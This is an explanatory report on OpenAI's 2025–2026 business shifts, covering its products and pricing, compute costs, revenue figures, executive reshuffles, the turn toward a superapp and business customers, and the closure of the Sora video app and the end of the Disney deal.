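# OpenAI's 2026 shift from Sora to a superapp and business customers

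## What was OpenAI's business in early 2026?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It trains large AI models and sells access to them. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that the founders originally planned to publish research papers and had no product or business model in mind. In 2019, needing far more money to scale up its models, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took investment from Microsoft. The nonprofit's board kept control, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end that arrangement, according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*. OpenAI has since reorganized as a public benefit corporation,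 a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Techzine, *Slack CEO moves to OpenAI to become Chief Revenue Officer*).

OpenAI sold to businesses before it sold to the public. Its first commercial product was the API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to an OpenAI model and get an answer back. Altman told Stratechery that in the days of GPT-3, an early model, copywriting was the only trade in which customers built real businesses on the API. Most of his colleagues did not expect much from ChatGPT either. OpenAI released it as a research preview, and each day's surge of new users broke the servers. OpenAI thus became a consumer company more or less by accident, while its sales to businesses also grew. The shift of March 2026 was largely a decision about which products should get the company's chips and attention.

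### What it sold, and who paid

ChatGPT answers questions, drafts and edits text, searches the web and makes images. Most people used it without paying. OpenAI also sold three consumer plans, which cost $8 a month (Go), $20 (Plus) and $200 (Pro) in the United States, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Go allowed ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free tier. Plus added models that reason at greater length, and Pro gave full access to the most powerful model. Employers and schools bought separate plans for their staff and students.

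On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to logged-in American adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go tiers. It chose each ad based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) presented the ads as a way to help pay for the infrastructure behind those two tiers. Free users could turn the ads off, but then they got fewer messages a day.

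API customers paid for what they used, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often only parts of words. It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's income came from the API. Altman announced early in 2026 that the API had added about $1 billion of annualized revenue in a single month, but The Decoder pointed out that this figure measured growth and didn't show the API's share of total revenue.

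Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, launched in April 2025. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A programmer can ask Codex to fix a bug, and it will search the code, change the files, run the tests and try again if they fail. By default it could edit files only in the folder where it was working, and it had to ask before running commands that needed wider permissions, such as network access. Codex came with the Plus, Pro and workplace plans, and customers who used up their allowance could buy credits. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a desktop version in *Introducing the Codex app* and opened Codex to Free and Go users for a limited time. OpenAI was already pitching it for spreadsheets, documents and project management as well as code.

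OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, for Mac computers in October 2025. Users could ask ChatGPT about the page on the screen, or let it open tabs and click through a task such as filling a grocery basket. The browser was free, but agent mode, the feature that carried out tasks, was only for paying users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

Sora made short videos with sound from a written description. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced the model and an app of the same name, where people could put themselves into clips, rework each other's clips and scroll through a feed. The app was free, within limits that depended on how many chips OpenAI could spare. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the company planned to charge later for extra videos when demand was high. Of the five products, Sora's income was the least tied to how much people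 used it.

Customers used these as separate products, and OpenAI planned to join most of them. *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) described the plan as a desktop "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas. Sora was not among the products listed. The word "superapp" usually refers to apps like WeChat, the Chinese messaging service in which people also pay bills, book taxis, shop and open small programs made by other companies. WeChat added outside services to a messenger, whereas OpenAI's superapp joins the company's own chatbot, coding agent, web browsing and other agents in one application, so that a user can state a task without first picking the right tool.

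### Why each answer costs money

A chatbot costs its owner money every time someone asks it a question, unlike ordinary software, which costs almost nothing per use. OpenAI's main models, the GPT series, generate an answer one token at a time, and each token requires another round of calculation on expensive chips. The industry calls these chips and the machine time on them "compute".

OpenAI released its GPT-5.4 model in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* listed the price for developers as $2.50 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. If a question and the conversation before it come to 1,000 tokens and the answer to 500, the input costs a quarter of a cent and the output three quarters, for a total of one cent.

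An agent uses far more tokens. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the task and a list of tools. The model's output names an action, such as opening a file. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on all of it. A long job can repeat this loop hundreds of times. To demonstrate the Codex app, OpenAI had Codex build a kart-racing game, which took more than 7 million tokens, or about as many as 4,700 of the one-cent exchanges. At GPT-5.4's prices, 7 million tokens cost $17.50 if all are fresh input and $105 if all are output. The bill would probably be nearer the bottom of that range or below it, because an agent resends much of the same text at every step and OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for input it has recently processed. The game is also an extreme case, because an automatic script kept prompting Codex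 to improve it. Still, one job like this could use up most of a $20 monthly subscription.

These are prices to customers, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. When it published its March results, OpenAI didn't say how much it costs to serve a free user or an agent user. But someone who chats for free costs a little and brings in almost no revenue, while someone who runs agents on a paid plan may cost hundreds of times as much. Whether the agent user is a good customer depends on how OpenAI charges. Under a flat monthly fee, the heaviest users can lose the company money, which is why the plans had usage limits and OpenAI sold credits on top. If the price rises with use, heavy users become its best customers. Businesses will often accept such a price when the work is worth more to them than they pay for the tokens.

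Another question was whether OpenAI had enough chips for all its needs. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), called compute the scarcest resource in AI and compared the company's supply of it with its revenue. She measured compute by the gigawatts of electric power it draws, and revenue at an annualized rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year (for example, one month's revenue times twelve).

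| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion |

That is close to $10 billion per gigawatt in every year. Friar concluded that more compute would have brought in more customers and more money, sooner. Three data points can't establish that, because a company that buys chips as its sales grow would show the same pattern, and she herself wrote that revenue pays for the next round of compute. But if she was even partly right, OpenAI could have earned money by using the chips that made free videos for other work.

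### The figures of 31 March 2026

OpenAI's (2026) announcement of its new funding round contains the fullest figures for this period. Later changes in the business are easiest to judge against these figures.

| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $2 billion a month |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | more than 900 million |
| ChatGPT subscribers | over 50 million |
| Enterprise share of revenue | more than 40% |
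| Weekly Codex users | over 2 million |
| Advertising | over $100 million annualized |

The post announced a funding round, so OpenAI had reason to choose flattering numbers, and it gave no figure for costs or losses. Its revenue claim matches an outside estimate reasonably well. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, put first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, an average of $1.9 billion a month, and a growing company would have been above that average by March.

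Two billion dollars a month is $24 billion annualized, though such figures can include different kinds of income. The $10 billion OpenAI reported in June 2025 included consumer products, business products and the API, but excluded licensing income from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to a news report that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. OpenAI didn't specify in its March post what the newer figure included.

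About one in eighteen weekly users was a subscriber. If enterprise brought in 40% of revenue, that was $800 million a month, which left $1.2 billion for everything else. Fifty million subscribers paying $20 each would come to $1 billion, which is roughly consistent with that figure, although many were on the cheaper Go plan and some paid for Pro. Advertising brought in a little over $8 million a month, less than half a percent of the total, so it had so far added very little revenue from the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT without paying.

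OpenAI did not define "enterprise". A large company's ChatGPT contract surely counts, but a two-person startup's API bill might or might not, and a freelance programmer who pays for Plus to use Codex could well be counted as a consumer. The enterprise share could therefore change without any customer changing what they buy. OpenAI also reported that weekly Codex users had grown fivefold in three months, which agrees with its other claim of more than 70% growth a month. But it had opened Codex to people on the free tier in February, so some of those 2 million users may have been paying nothing.

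### The people

Six executives recur in the story. Their roles in late March 2026 were these:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive, had just told staff that he would concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centers, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder and president, ran the company's "scaling" organization.
- Fidji Simo, a former chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, ran products and business operations, and oversaw more than half of the workforce by the account of Fortune (2026).
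- Sarah Friar was chief financial officer.
- Mark Chen was chief research officer, and had just taken charge of safety as well.
- Denise Dresser, who had run the workplace messaging company Slack, had been chief revenue officer since December 2025, with responsibility for sales to businesses, as OpenAI (2025) announced.

Simo's title changed that month from CEO of applications to CEO of AGI deployment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can match human experts at most economically valuable mental work. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney* linked the new title to the move to a single superapp.

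### The shift in outline

In mid-March 2026 Simo told employees that OpenAI would pause its "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). On 24 March the company announced that it would close Sora, and the app stopped working on 26 April. On 31 March it announced $122 billion in committed capital, meaning money that investors have promised, and made its case for the superapp in the same post. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Brockman took over the product organization when Simo went on medical leave at the start of April. That month he gave the fullest public explanation of the company's March decision to bet on GPT models, agents that operate a computer, and customers at work. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for multi-step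 professional tasks, and withdrew Atlas as a separate product.

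## How often did OpenAI change direction in 2025 and 2026?

Between May 2025 and December 2026, OpenAI's leaders redirected the company four times. In 2025 they expanded into new consumer products, and that December they moved staff back to ChatGPT. In March 2026 they turned toward coding and business customers. In December 2026 they ranked revenue above the number of users. Two other changes could also be counted. OpenAI merged its product teams in May 2026 and slowed its work on new models in August, but the merger carried out the March decision and the slowdown was about safety.

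### The expansion of 2025

Altman hired Simo in May 2025 to run a new applications division, which left him more time for research and infrastructure, according to eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role to Prioritize Health* (2026). On 21 May, Altman and Jony Ive, who had led the iPhone's design at Apple, released a video about a device they were developing. Viewers had to guess what the device was, and Lovejoy's *The io device is mysterious and important* (2025) nominated the video as the most frustrating of the year. OpenAI also bought Ive's company, io Products.

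In September OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy from Walmart, Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants without leaving ChatGPT. Rumage recorded that it also announced a jobs platform that month to match employers with workers skilled in AI. OpenAI released the Sora app with its video feed in September too, and the Atlas browser in October.

Altman explained the reasoning that month in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. He expected most people to want a single AI service that knows them and helps them at home and at work. The apps, the API and the device were all ways of reaching it. He compared running OpenAI to investing in startups, with internal projects like Sora as the startups, and said he would have liked to approve dozens more ideas.

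The interviewer said he used to think OpenAI should concentrate its limited chips on fewer products. Altman replied that the company was getting a lot more capacity. He was also confident about Instant Checkout, although social networks had abandoned similar features, but said "maybe we will learn some lesson that everybody else learned". OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout about six months after launching it.

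### The code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Red is the highest level on OpenAI's internal urgency scale, which starts at yellow, and the company had earlier declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. The immediate cause was Google's release of Gemini 3 in November. Gizmodo reported that many users, including Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, thought the model considerably better than ChatGPT. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

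Altman wrote that it was a critical time for ChatGPT and that OpenAI would make it faster, more reliable and more personal, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). To free people for that work, he delayed advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, the Associated Press (2025) reported. OpenAI had presented the agents and Pulse only a few months earlier.

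When Altman postponed advertising, OpenAI had not yet publicly acknowledged that it was working on ads, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to improve ChatGPT and delay initiatives like advertising, report says* (2025). The decision also delayed income, and Search Engine Land reported that, by OpenAI's own forecasts, the company needed about $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable.

The delays were short. In January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI showed its first ads on 9 February, ten weeks after the memo. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* said new launches seemed to have continued at the usual pace.

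In December, Altman wanted a better everyday chatbot and was willing to delay work on agents, but by March agents were near the top of the company's priorities. The change was probably smaller than it sounds, because press accounts differ on which agents the memo delayed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing The Information, described the delayed work as autonomous agents in general, whereas the Wall Street Journal mentioned only agents for health and shopping. OpenAI did keep working on Codex, and released the desktop version in February.

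### The all-hands meeting of March 2026

Simo told an all-hands meeting in March 2026 that OpenAI's tendency to "do everything all at once" had let its rival Anthropic catch up in coding and business sales. She wanted the company to stop chasing "side quests" and complained that spreading its teams over so many products slowed its work and made it harder to make any of them good enough. She also told staff that they were still in a code red, according to Tech Brew, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's report.

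The executives had not yet decided what to cut, but they had already started with shopping. The Information had reported early in the month that OpenAI was retreating from selling goods directly inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI confirmed the change on 24 March, the day it announced the end of Sora. Rumage wrote that handling retailers' transactions had proved harder than OpenAI expected, a stated reason that had little to do with focus.

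"Adult mode", a plan to let verified adults have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT, lasted a little longer. Some of OpenAI's advisers objected to it. At the time of the all-hands, OpenAI still intended to go ahead despite technical setbacks, but by mid-April it had paused the plan "indefinitely".

When rumors spread that the hardware project would be next, Altman quickly denied them. At the start of April, Simo announced that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a technology talk show that streams live for three hours every weekday. She said she was impressed by the team's instincts for communications and marketing. It is hard to see how a talk show serves coding or business customers, and the purchase came only weeks after she warned her staff about distractions.

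### What became of the side projects

Advertising went from a postponed idea to an established business. Its annualized revenue rose from just over $100 million at the end of March to $1 billion by 31 August. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) called ads one "pillar" of the company's business, alongside subscriptions, enterprise products and the API. OpenAI had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries.

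Those 100,000 are all the advertisers who have ever run a campaign on ChatGPT, so some may have tried it once and left. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that several days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were discussing on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads were not performing for them. In October OpenAI introduced a visual ad format and more tools for measuring results, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Even at $1 billion, ads made up at most a fortieth of the company's annualized revenue, which Parekh's *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026) put at over $40 billion in August, citing the Financial Times.

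OpenAI kept the Ive device through every round of cuts, but it was still not on sale. In March Axios, citing court filings, reported that it would not ship before February 2027. Apple later sued OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets. Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*, wrote in July that OpenAI still planned to unveil the product in 2026 and release it in 2027. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, cited Bloomberg's description of a smart speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* added, also from Bloomberg's reporting, that it is shaped like a doughnut and will cost more than $300.

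OpenAI also continued with Pulse and health. In April, Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* about Pulse, which he described as a current ChatGPT feature that suggests things each day that a user might find interesting. In May, OpenAI put Ashley Alexander, who had led its health products, in charge of the whole consumer unit, according to a WIRED report quoted by Parekh in *AI: OpenAI's rolling internal 'Code Reds'*.

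| Project | Fate | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora app | Cut | Closed in April 2026; the research continues for robotics | Kantrowitz |
| Instant Checkout | Cut | ChatGPT compares products; retailers can take payment in their own ChatGPT apps (April 2026) | Rumage |
| Adult mode | Paused | On hold indefinitely (April 2026) | Rumage |
| Atlas | Cut as a separate product | Withdrawn in July 2026 | eWeek |
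| Pulse | Delayed, then kept | A feature of ChatGPT (April 2026) | Kantrowitz |
| Health | Agents delayed, ChatGPT Health kept | Health lead promoted to run consumer products (May 2026) | Parekh |
| Advertising | Delayed, then revived | In 89 countries (October 2026) | OpenAI |
| Ive device | Kept | In development, with a possible launch in 2027 (August 2026) | Free Press Journal |
| Robotics | Kept | About 100 people teaching a robotic arm household tasks (April 2026) | Rumage |
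| Jobs platform | Kept | In development, with a launch promised by mid-2026 (April 2026) | Rumage |

OpenAI cut or paused four of the ten and kept six, although some of those with an April date may have changed since. Most of the six it kept are consumer products.

### Who ran the products

Simo announced the retreat from side quests but left others to carry it out when she went on medical leave in April for a chronic illness. She expected to be away for several weeks. Axios reported that Brockman ran products while Friar, Dresser and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon divided business and operations. Dresser also took on most of chief operating officer Brad Lightcap's work when he moved to special projects. Three senior people left the company that month: Bill Peebles, the head of Sora; Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's workspace for scientists; and Srinivas Narayanan, the technology chief for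 business applications.

Brockman's temporary job became official on 15 May. OpenAI combined ChatGPT, Codex and the API under one core product team and put Thibault Sottiaux, who had been running Codex, in charge. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT since its launch, moved from consumer to enterprise products. Brockman told staff in a memo that the aim was "to win across both consumer and enterprise".

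In July Simo moved from her full-time role to a part-time advisory one because her recovery would take much longer than she had expected. Brockman, Friar and Kwon split her duties, and Dresser began reporting to Brockman. Dresser left the following month, after eight months as chief revenue officer, and OpenAI (2026) named Dali Rajic as her successor. The same week, Lightcap announced that he was leaving to "start something new" (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). By then Brockman ran consumer products, enterprise products and the infrastructure program, and The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* described him as the company's day-to-day operational leader.

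There is little evidence that the many departures were a revolt against the new strategy. Simo left because of her health, and OpenAI told WIRED that she had worked directly with Brockman on the May reorganization. Parekh thought the changes were deliberate and meant to put one operator in charge before OpenAI goes public, though he found it unusual for so many to come so close together. The executive who had explained the March decision now controlled most of what he needed to carry it out.

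### From the March decision to the December memo

Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that in August OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). This affected the company's pace rather than its choice of products. The same month, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made mistakes and was behind where it had wanted to be in both product direction and the early training of its models, according to ifanr's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of the magazine's article.

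The next change came on 3 December, when Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's most important measure, ahead of weekly users, in a memo to staff. He called weekly users a "proxy" that takes a second step to turn into revenue, and asked employees to consider what a project would earn before starting it, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI expects to hold its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in 2027.

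Time-discounted revenue is expected future revenue, reduced according to how long it will take to arrive. At an illustrative discount rate of 25% a year, $100 million expected in six months counts as about $89 million today, while the same sum expected in two years counts as $64 million. A company that ranks its projects this way will prefer the quick ones, and Brockman told staff that most projects should aim for about six months because two years is "an eternity in AI". He made exceptions for long-term bets such as using AI to develop drugs, and for keeping OpenAI's reasoning models at the frontier, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the same Bloomberg story.

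On the day of the memo, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. Brockman would have known that figure when he wrote to staff. He justified the new measure by citing the scrutiny that a public company faces, but the shortfall was also a good reason for it.

### No settled strategy, or an order of work?

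By spring 2026 some journalists treated the changes as a habit. Kantrowitz introduced his April interview with Brockman by saying that OpenAI was shifting strategies "yet again". In March Martin Peers of The Information wondered how much the company's "somewhat chaotic approach to management" would matter to investors once it went public, although he thought OpenAI looked calm compared with Elon Musk's companies.

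Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was deciding what to do first, and that a personal assistant and an AI that can take on hard tasks were at the top of his ranked list. He said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two, so everything below them had to wait. He described this as a matter of "sequencing and timing" rather than the importance of each project.

Scarce compute is a good explanation for closing Sora, because generating video takes a lot of computing power. It works less well for the other cuts. A checkout button needs very few chips. Adult mode would have run on the same kind of model as ordinary chat, and technical problems and objections from staff and advisers held it up. Simo's explanation, that the teams were spread too thin, covers more of the cuts, though it makes the purchase of a talk show harder to understand.

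OpenAI also knew about the shortage before March. In the October interview in which he promised more capacity, Altman said it was "brutally difficult" to build enough infrastructure to meet demand. OpenAI had released Sora, with its free videos, only days earlier. If compute was already that tight, the ranking Brockman described in April could have come before the launch.

Some of the changes only set the order of work. In the code red, OpenAI delayed advertising, Pulse and health, then went on with all three. But it reversed itself on the Sora app, Instant Checkout and adult mode, each of which it had launched or promised and then withdrew. Atlas was a partial reversal, because OpenAI planned to keep web browsing in the superapp. The December memo reversed an earlier choice of what to measure, though a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still plans to add weekly users.

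The superapp itself was hardly a change of direction. In October 2025, Altman told Stratechery that he wanted one AI service for home and work, that he expected consumer and enterprise products to converge, and that OpenAI had long been thinking about how to unify the API with its consumer business. Brockman acted on that idea seven months later when he merged the ChatGPT, Codex and API teams. The critics are right that OpenAI kept changing its mind about individual products, and Altman's admission to TIME supports them. But its long-term aim seems to have been fairly steady, and it misjudged how many separate products it could support.

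Brockman also denied that OpenAI was moving from consumers to businesses, and some evidence supported him. A personal assistant was one of his two priorities, the ads depend on a huge free audience, and the Ive device is for consumers. But Simo had described the same decision to staff as a focus on coding and business users, the longtime head of ChatGPT now worked on enterprise products, and in August Friar told investors that enterprise had become the larger part of the business. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, had told Tech Brew in March that ChatGPT's consumer features would increasingly serve as a funnel to enterprise sales.

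The December memo makes the denial harder to maintain. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users that month, 100 million of them paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网科技. Under Brockman's new measure, the other 1.1 billion matter only for the ads they see and for what they or their employers may later pay.

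## Why did OpenAI close Sora?

OpenAI closed Sora mainly because making videos took chips that it wanted for coding and business products, and too few people used the app to justify the chips it used. Its executives said publicly that they wanted the chips for other products, and outside estimates of Sora's use support the claim that it had too few users. Reporters also suggested legal risk and a planned stock market listing as motives. Both probably contributed, but the evidence for them is weaker.

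### From launch to shutdown

Researchers Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that simulate the physical world by generating video. OpenAI previewed their work as Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. By then, according to VentureBeat (2026), Runway, Luma and the Chinese companies Kling and Minimax also had impressive video models.

*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, is the fullest account of what followed. The Sora team worked apart from the people who built OpenAI's language models and kept its work secret from the rest of the company. Other researchers could see on an internal dashboard how OpenAI divided its chips, and Sora's large share surprised some of them.

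OpenAI released the Sora 2 model and the app on 30 September 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company suggested that this might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the original ChatGPT. Each clip ran for 10 seconds and took a few minutes to make. Although people needed an invitation to use the app, it reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Some employees worried from the start that an app designed to hold people's attention would hurt OpenAI's brand, or that its safeguards would not be enough.

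Disputes over the videos soon followed. OpenAI had set fairly loose copyright limits, and users made clips of famous characters and dead celebrities. Martin Luther King Jr. was a popular subject, and users showed him dreaming of a new season of the video game Fortnite. King's estate complained, and OpenAI removed his likeness. It also restricted videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers, but only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reports that the film studios' trade group and the actor Bryan Cranston also objected. Altman responded by changing Sora's copyright controls.

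Advocacy groups and academics had a broader complaint about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people. Sam Gregory runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI. He told Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, that Sora had made it normal for people to doubt what they saw, whether comedy or war footage. He expected that damage to outlast the app.

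OpenAI kept working on Sora until the day before it announced the closure. On Monday 23 March it published a post about using Sora safely, describing stricter protections for videos that feature children and teenagers. Some of the Sora team learned of the closure on Tuesday morning, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. OpenAI announced it later that day in a short post on X, without giving dates for the closure.

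OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the last day of the Sora API, according to its help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Users could export their clips and spend unused Sora credits on Codex.

### Use, cost and revenue

Nearly all the figures for Sora's use and cost are outside estimates or come from unnamed people. The best figures are for downloads, which Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, estimated at 2.5 million in October 2025, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. By then Sora had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States.

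Sora attracted fewer new users and also lost existing ones. Jin and Toonkel cited estimates from Similarweb, a firm that tracks website and app traffic, that Sora had about a million users worldwide soon after launch and fewer than 500,000 in later months. These are probably daily users, since a monthly count should have been higher when 2.5 million people downloaded the app in October alone.

Estimates of what Sora cost differ widely. A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that it was losing about $1 million a day. Defector put the loss at $15 million a day, and Sacra's *OpenAI reallocates GPUs to coding and enterprise* estimated the cost of Sora's compute at the same amount. Sacra also estimated that a 10-second clip took one chip about 40 minutes to generate, and Outlook Respawn put the cost of a clip at $1.30. These last two figures are consistent, because they imply that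 an hour on a chip costs about $1.95, which is a believable price.

If each clip cost $1.30, dividing either daily total by $1.30 gives the number of clips people would have had to make for that total to be right.

| Daily cost | Clips a day | Clips per user, with 1 million users | Clips per user, with 500,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about 770,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| $15 million | about 11.5 million | 12 | 23 |

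The lower figure is much easier to believe. Many people who open a video app only watch, so for the average to reach 12 or 23 clips each, the rest would have to make an enormous number. The higher figure is even less likely if Similarweb was counting weekly or monthly users. It might fit a few busy days after the launch, but not the winter. The calculation leaves out clips that developers made through the API, though developers paid for those.

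A loss of $1 million a day spread over 500,000 users is $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month. That is three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription, for an app that most people used for free. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* put Sora's lifetime revenue at $1.4 million to $2.1 million, which would equal about two days of losses. The figure appears to be an estimate of in-app purchases.

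OpenAI could have afforded the loss, which at $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or about 1.5% of the company's annualized revenue in March 2026. The more serious problem was that Sora took up chips OpenAI could have used for other work.

### The Disney deal

OpenAI announced its agreement with Disney on 11 December 2025, when Sora's downloads were already falling. Under the three-year deal, Sora users could make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters, and Disney would show a selection of the videos on Disney+. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI, use OpenAI's API to build new products and give its employees ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and involved no cash fee for the characters.

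The agreement mattered to Hollywood because Disney is one of the most aggressive defenders of copyright. The day before, Disney had accused Google in a letter of infringing its copyrights "on a massive scale". Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*, reported one expert's view that OpenAI had made itself "indispensable". Disney saw the agreement as proof that it could make a business of licensing its characters to AI companies.

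But the two companies had not finalized the deal. OpenAI said in December that it was "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements", according to *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans*, and it still needed the approval of both boards. The companies kept preparing for it anyway. In February Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told investors that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. OpenAI began testing a version of Sora for businesses, which Disney hoped to use from the spring for marketing and special effects.

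Accounts of how Disney learned of the closure differ. Reuters reported that teams from the two companies met on Monday evening to work on a Sora project, and that Disney's team got the news 30 minutes after the meeting. One person called it "a big rug-pull". Jin and Toonkel wrote that many Disney executives found out less than an hour before the public announcement on Tuesday. Altman later said that he had given advance notice to Iger and his successor as chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, and that D'Amaro's first words were "I get it". All three accounts could be true if Altman told Iger and D'Amaro early and the news reached everyone else at Disney late.

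OpenAI had already withdrawn Sora, on which most of its partnership with Disney depended, when some headlines said Disney was pulling out. The investment never closed, and no money changed hands. Michael Traube, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, speculated that OpenAI might have deliberately delayed the paperwork once it expected to close Sora, but he also said that nobody can put a billion dollars of new equity into a company very quickly.

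Altman said OpenAI and Disney were still looking for something to do together, and TheWrap reported that they were reconsidering Disney's plans to use the API and ChatGPT. Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as effectively dormant and said Disney was talking to more than a dozen other partners about AI tools. *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨* (毕, 2026) reports that Disney made a different kind of agreement with TikTok in August, one that lets the app's creators use material from hundreds of films, including Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars titles.

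### Four explanations

OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its farewell post or on its help page, but its representatives all gave reporters roughly the same one. On the day of the announcement, a spokesperson told Engadget that OpenAI was ending the app and API "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the Sora team would turn to research for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). OpenAI told the BBC that it wanted to concentrate on robotics and agents, according to City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset*. Friar told CNBC, "We just are facing a lack of compute." Altman said "It's always about compute" in his first interview after the closure.

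Altman added that three or six months earlier he had not expected the next models, and the agents they could run, to be so promising. He compared the decision to OpenAI's choice at the time of GPT-3 to shut down several projects that were going well, including robotics, to concentrate on language models.

This is also the most flattering explanation, because a chip shortage suggests that customers want more than OpenAI can supply, which sounds better to investors than people losing interest in Sora. But anonymous sources gave similar accounts. One told Reuters that Sora left other teams with less computing power, and Reuters reported that executives had been debating Sora's future for some time. Jin and Toonkel's sources said that OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a model code-named Spud and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Heath, who had visited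 OpenAI's offices that day, also concluded in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) that the chips were more useful elsewhere. Most of these people presumably worked at OpenAI or dealt with it closely, so their accounts are not fully independent of the official one.

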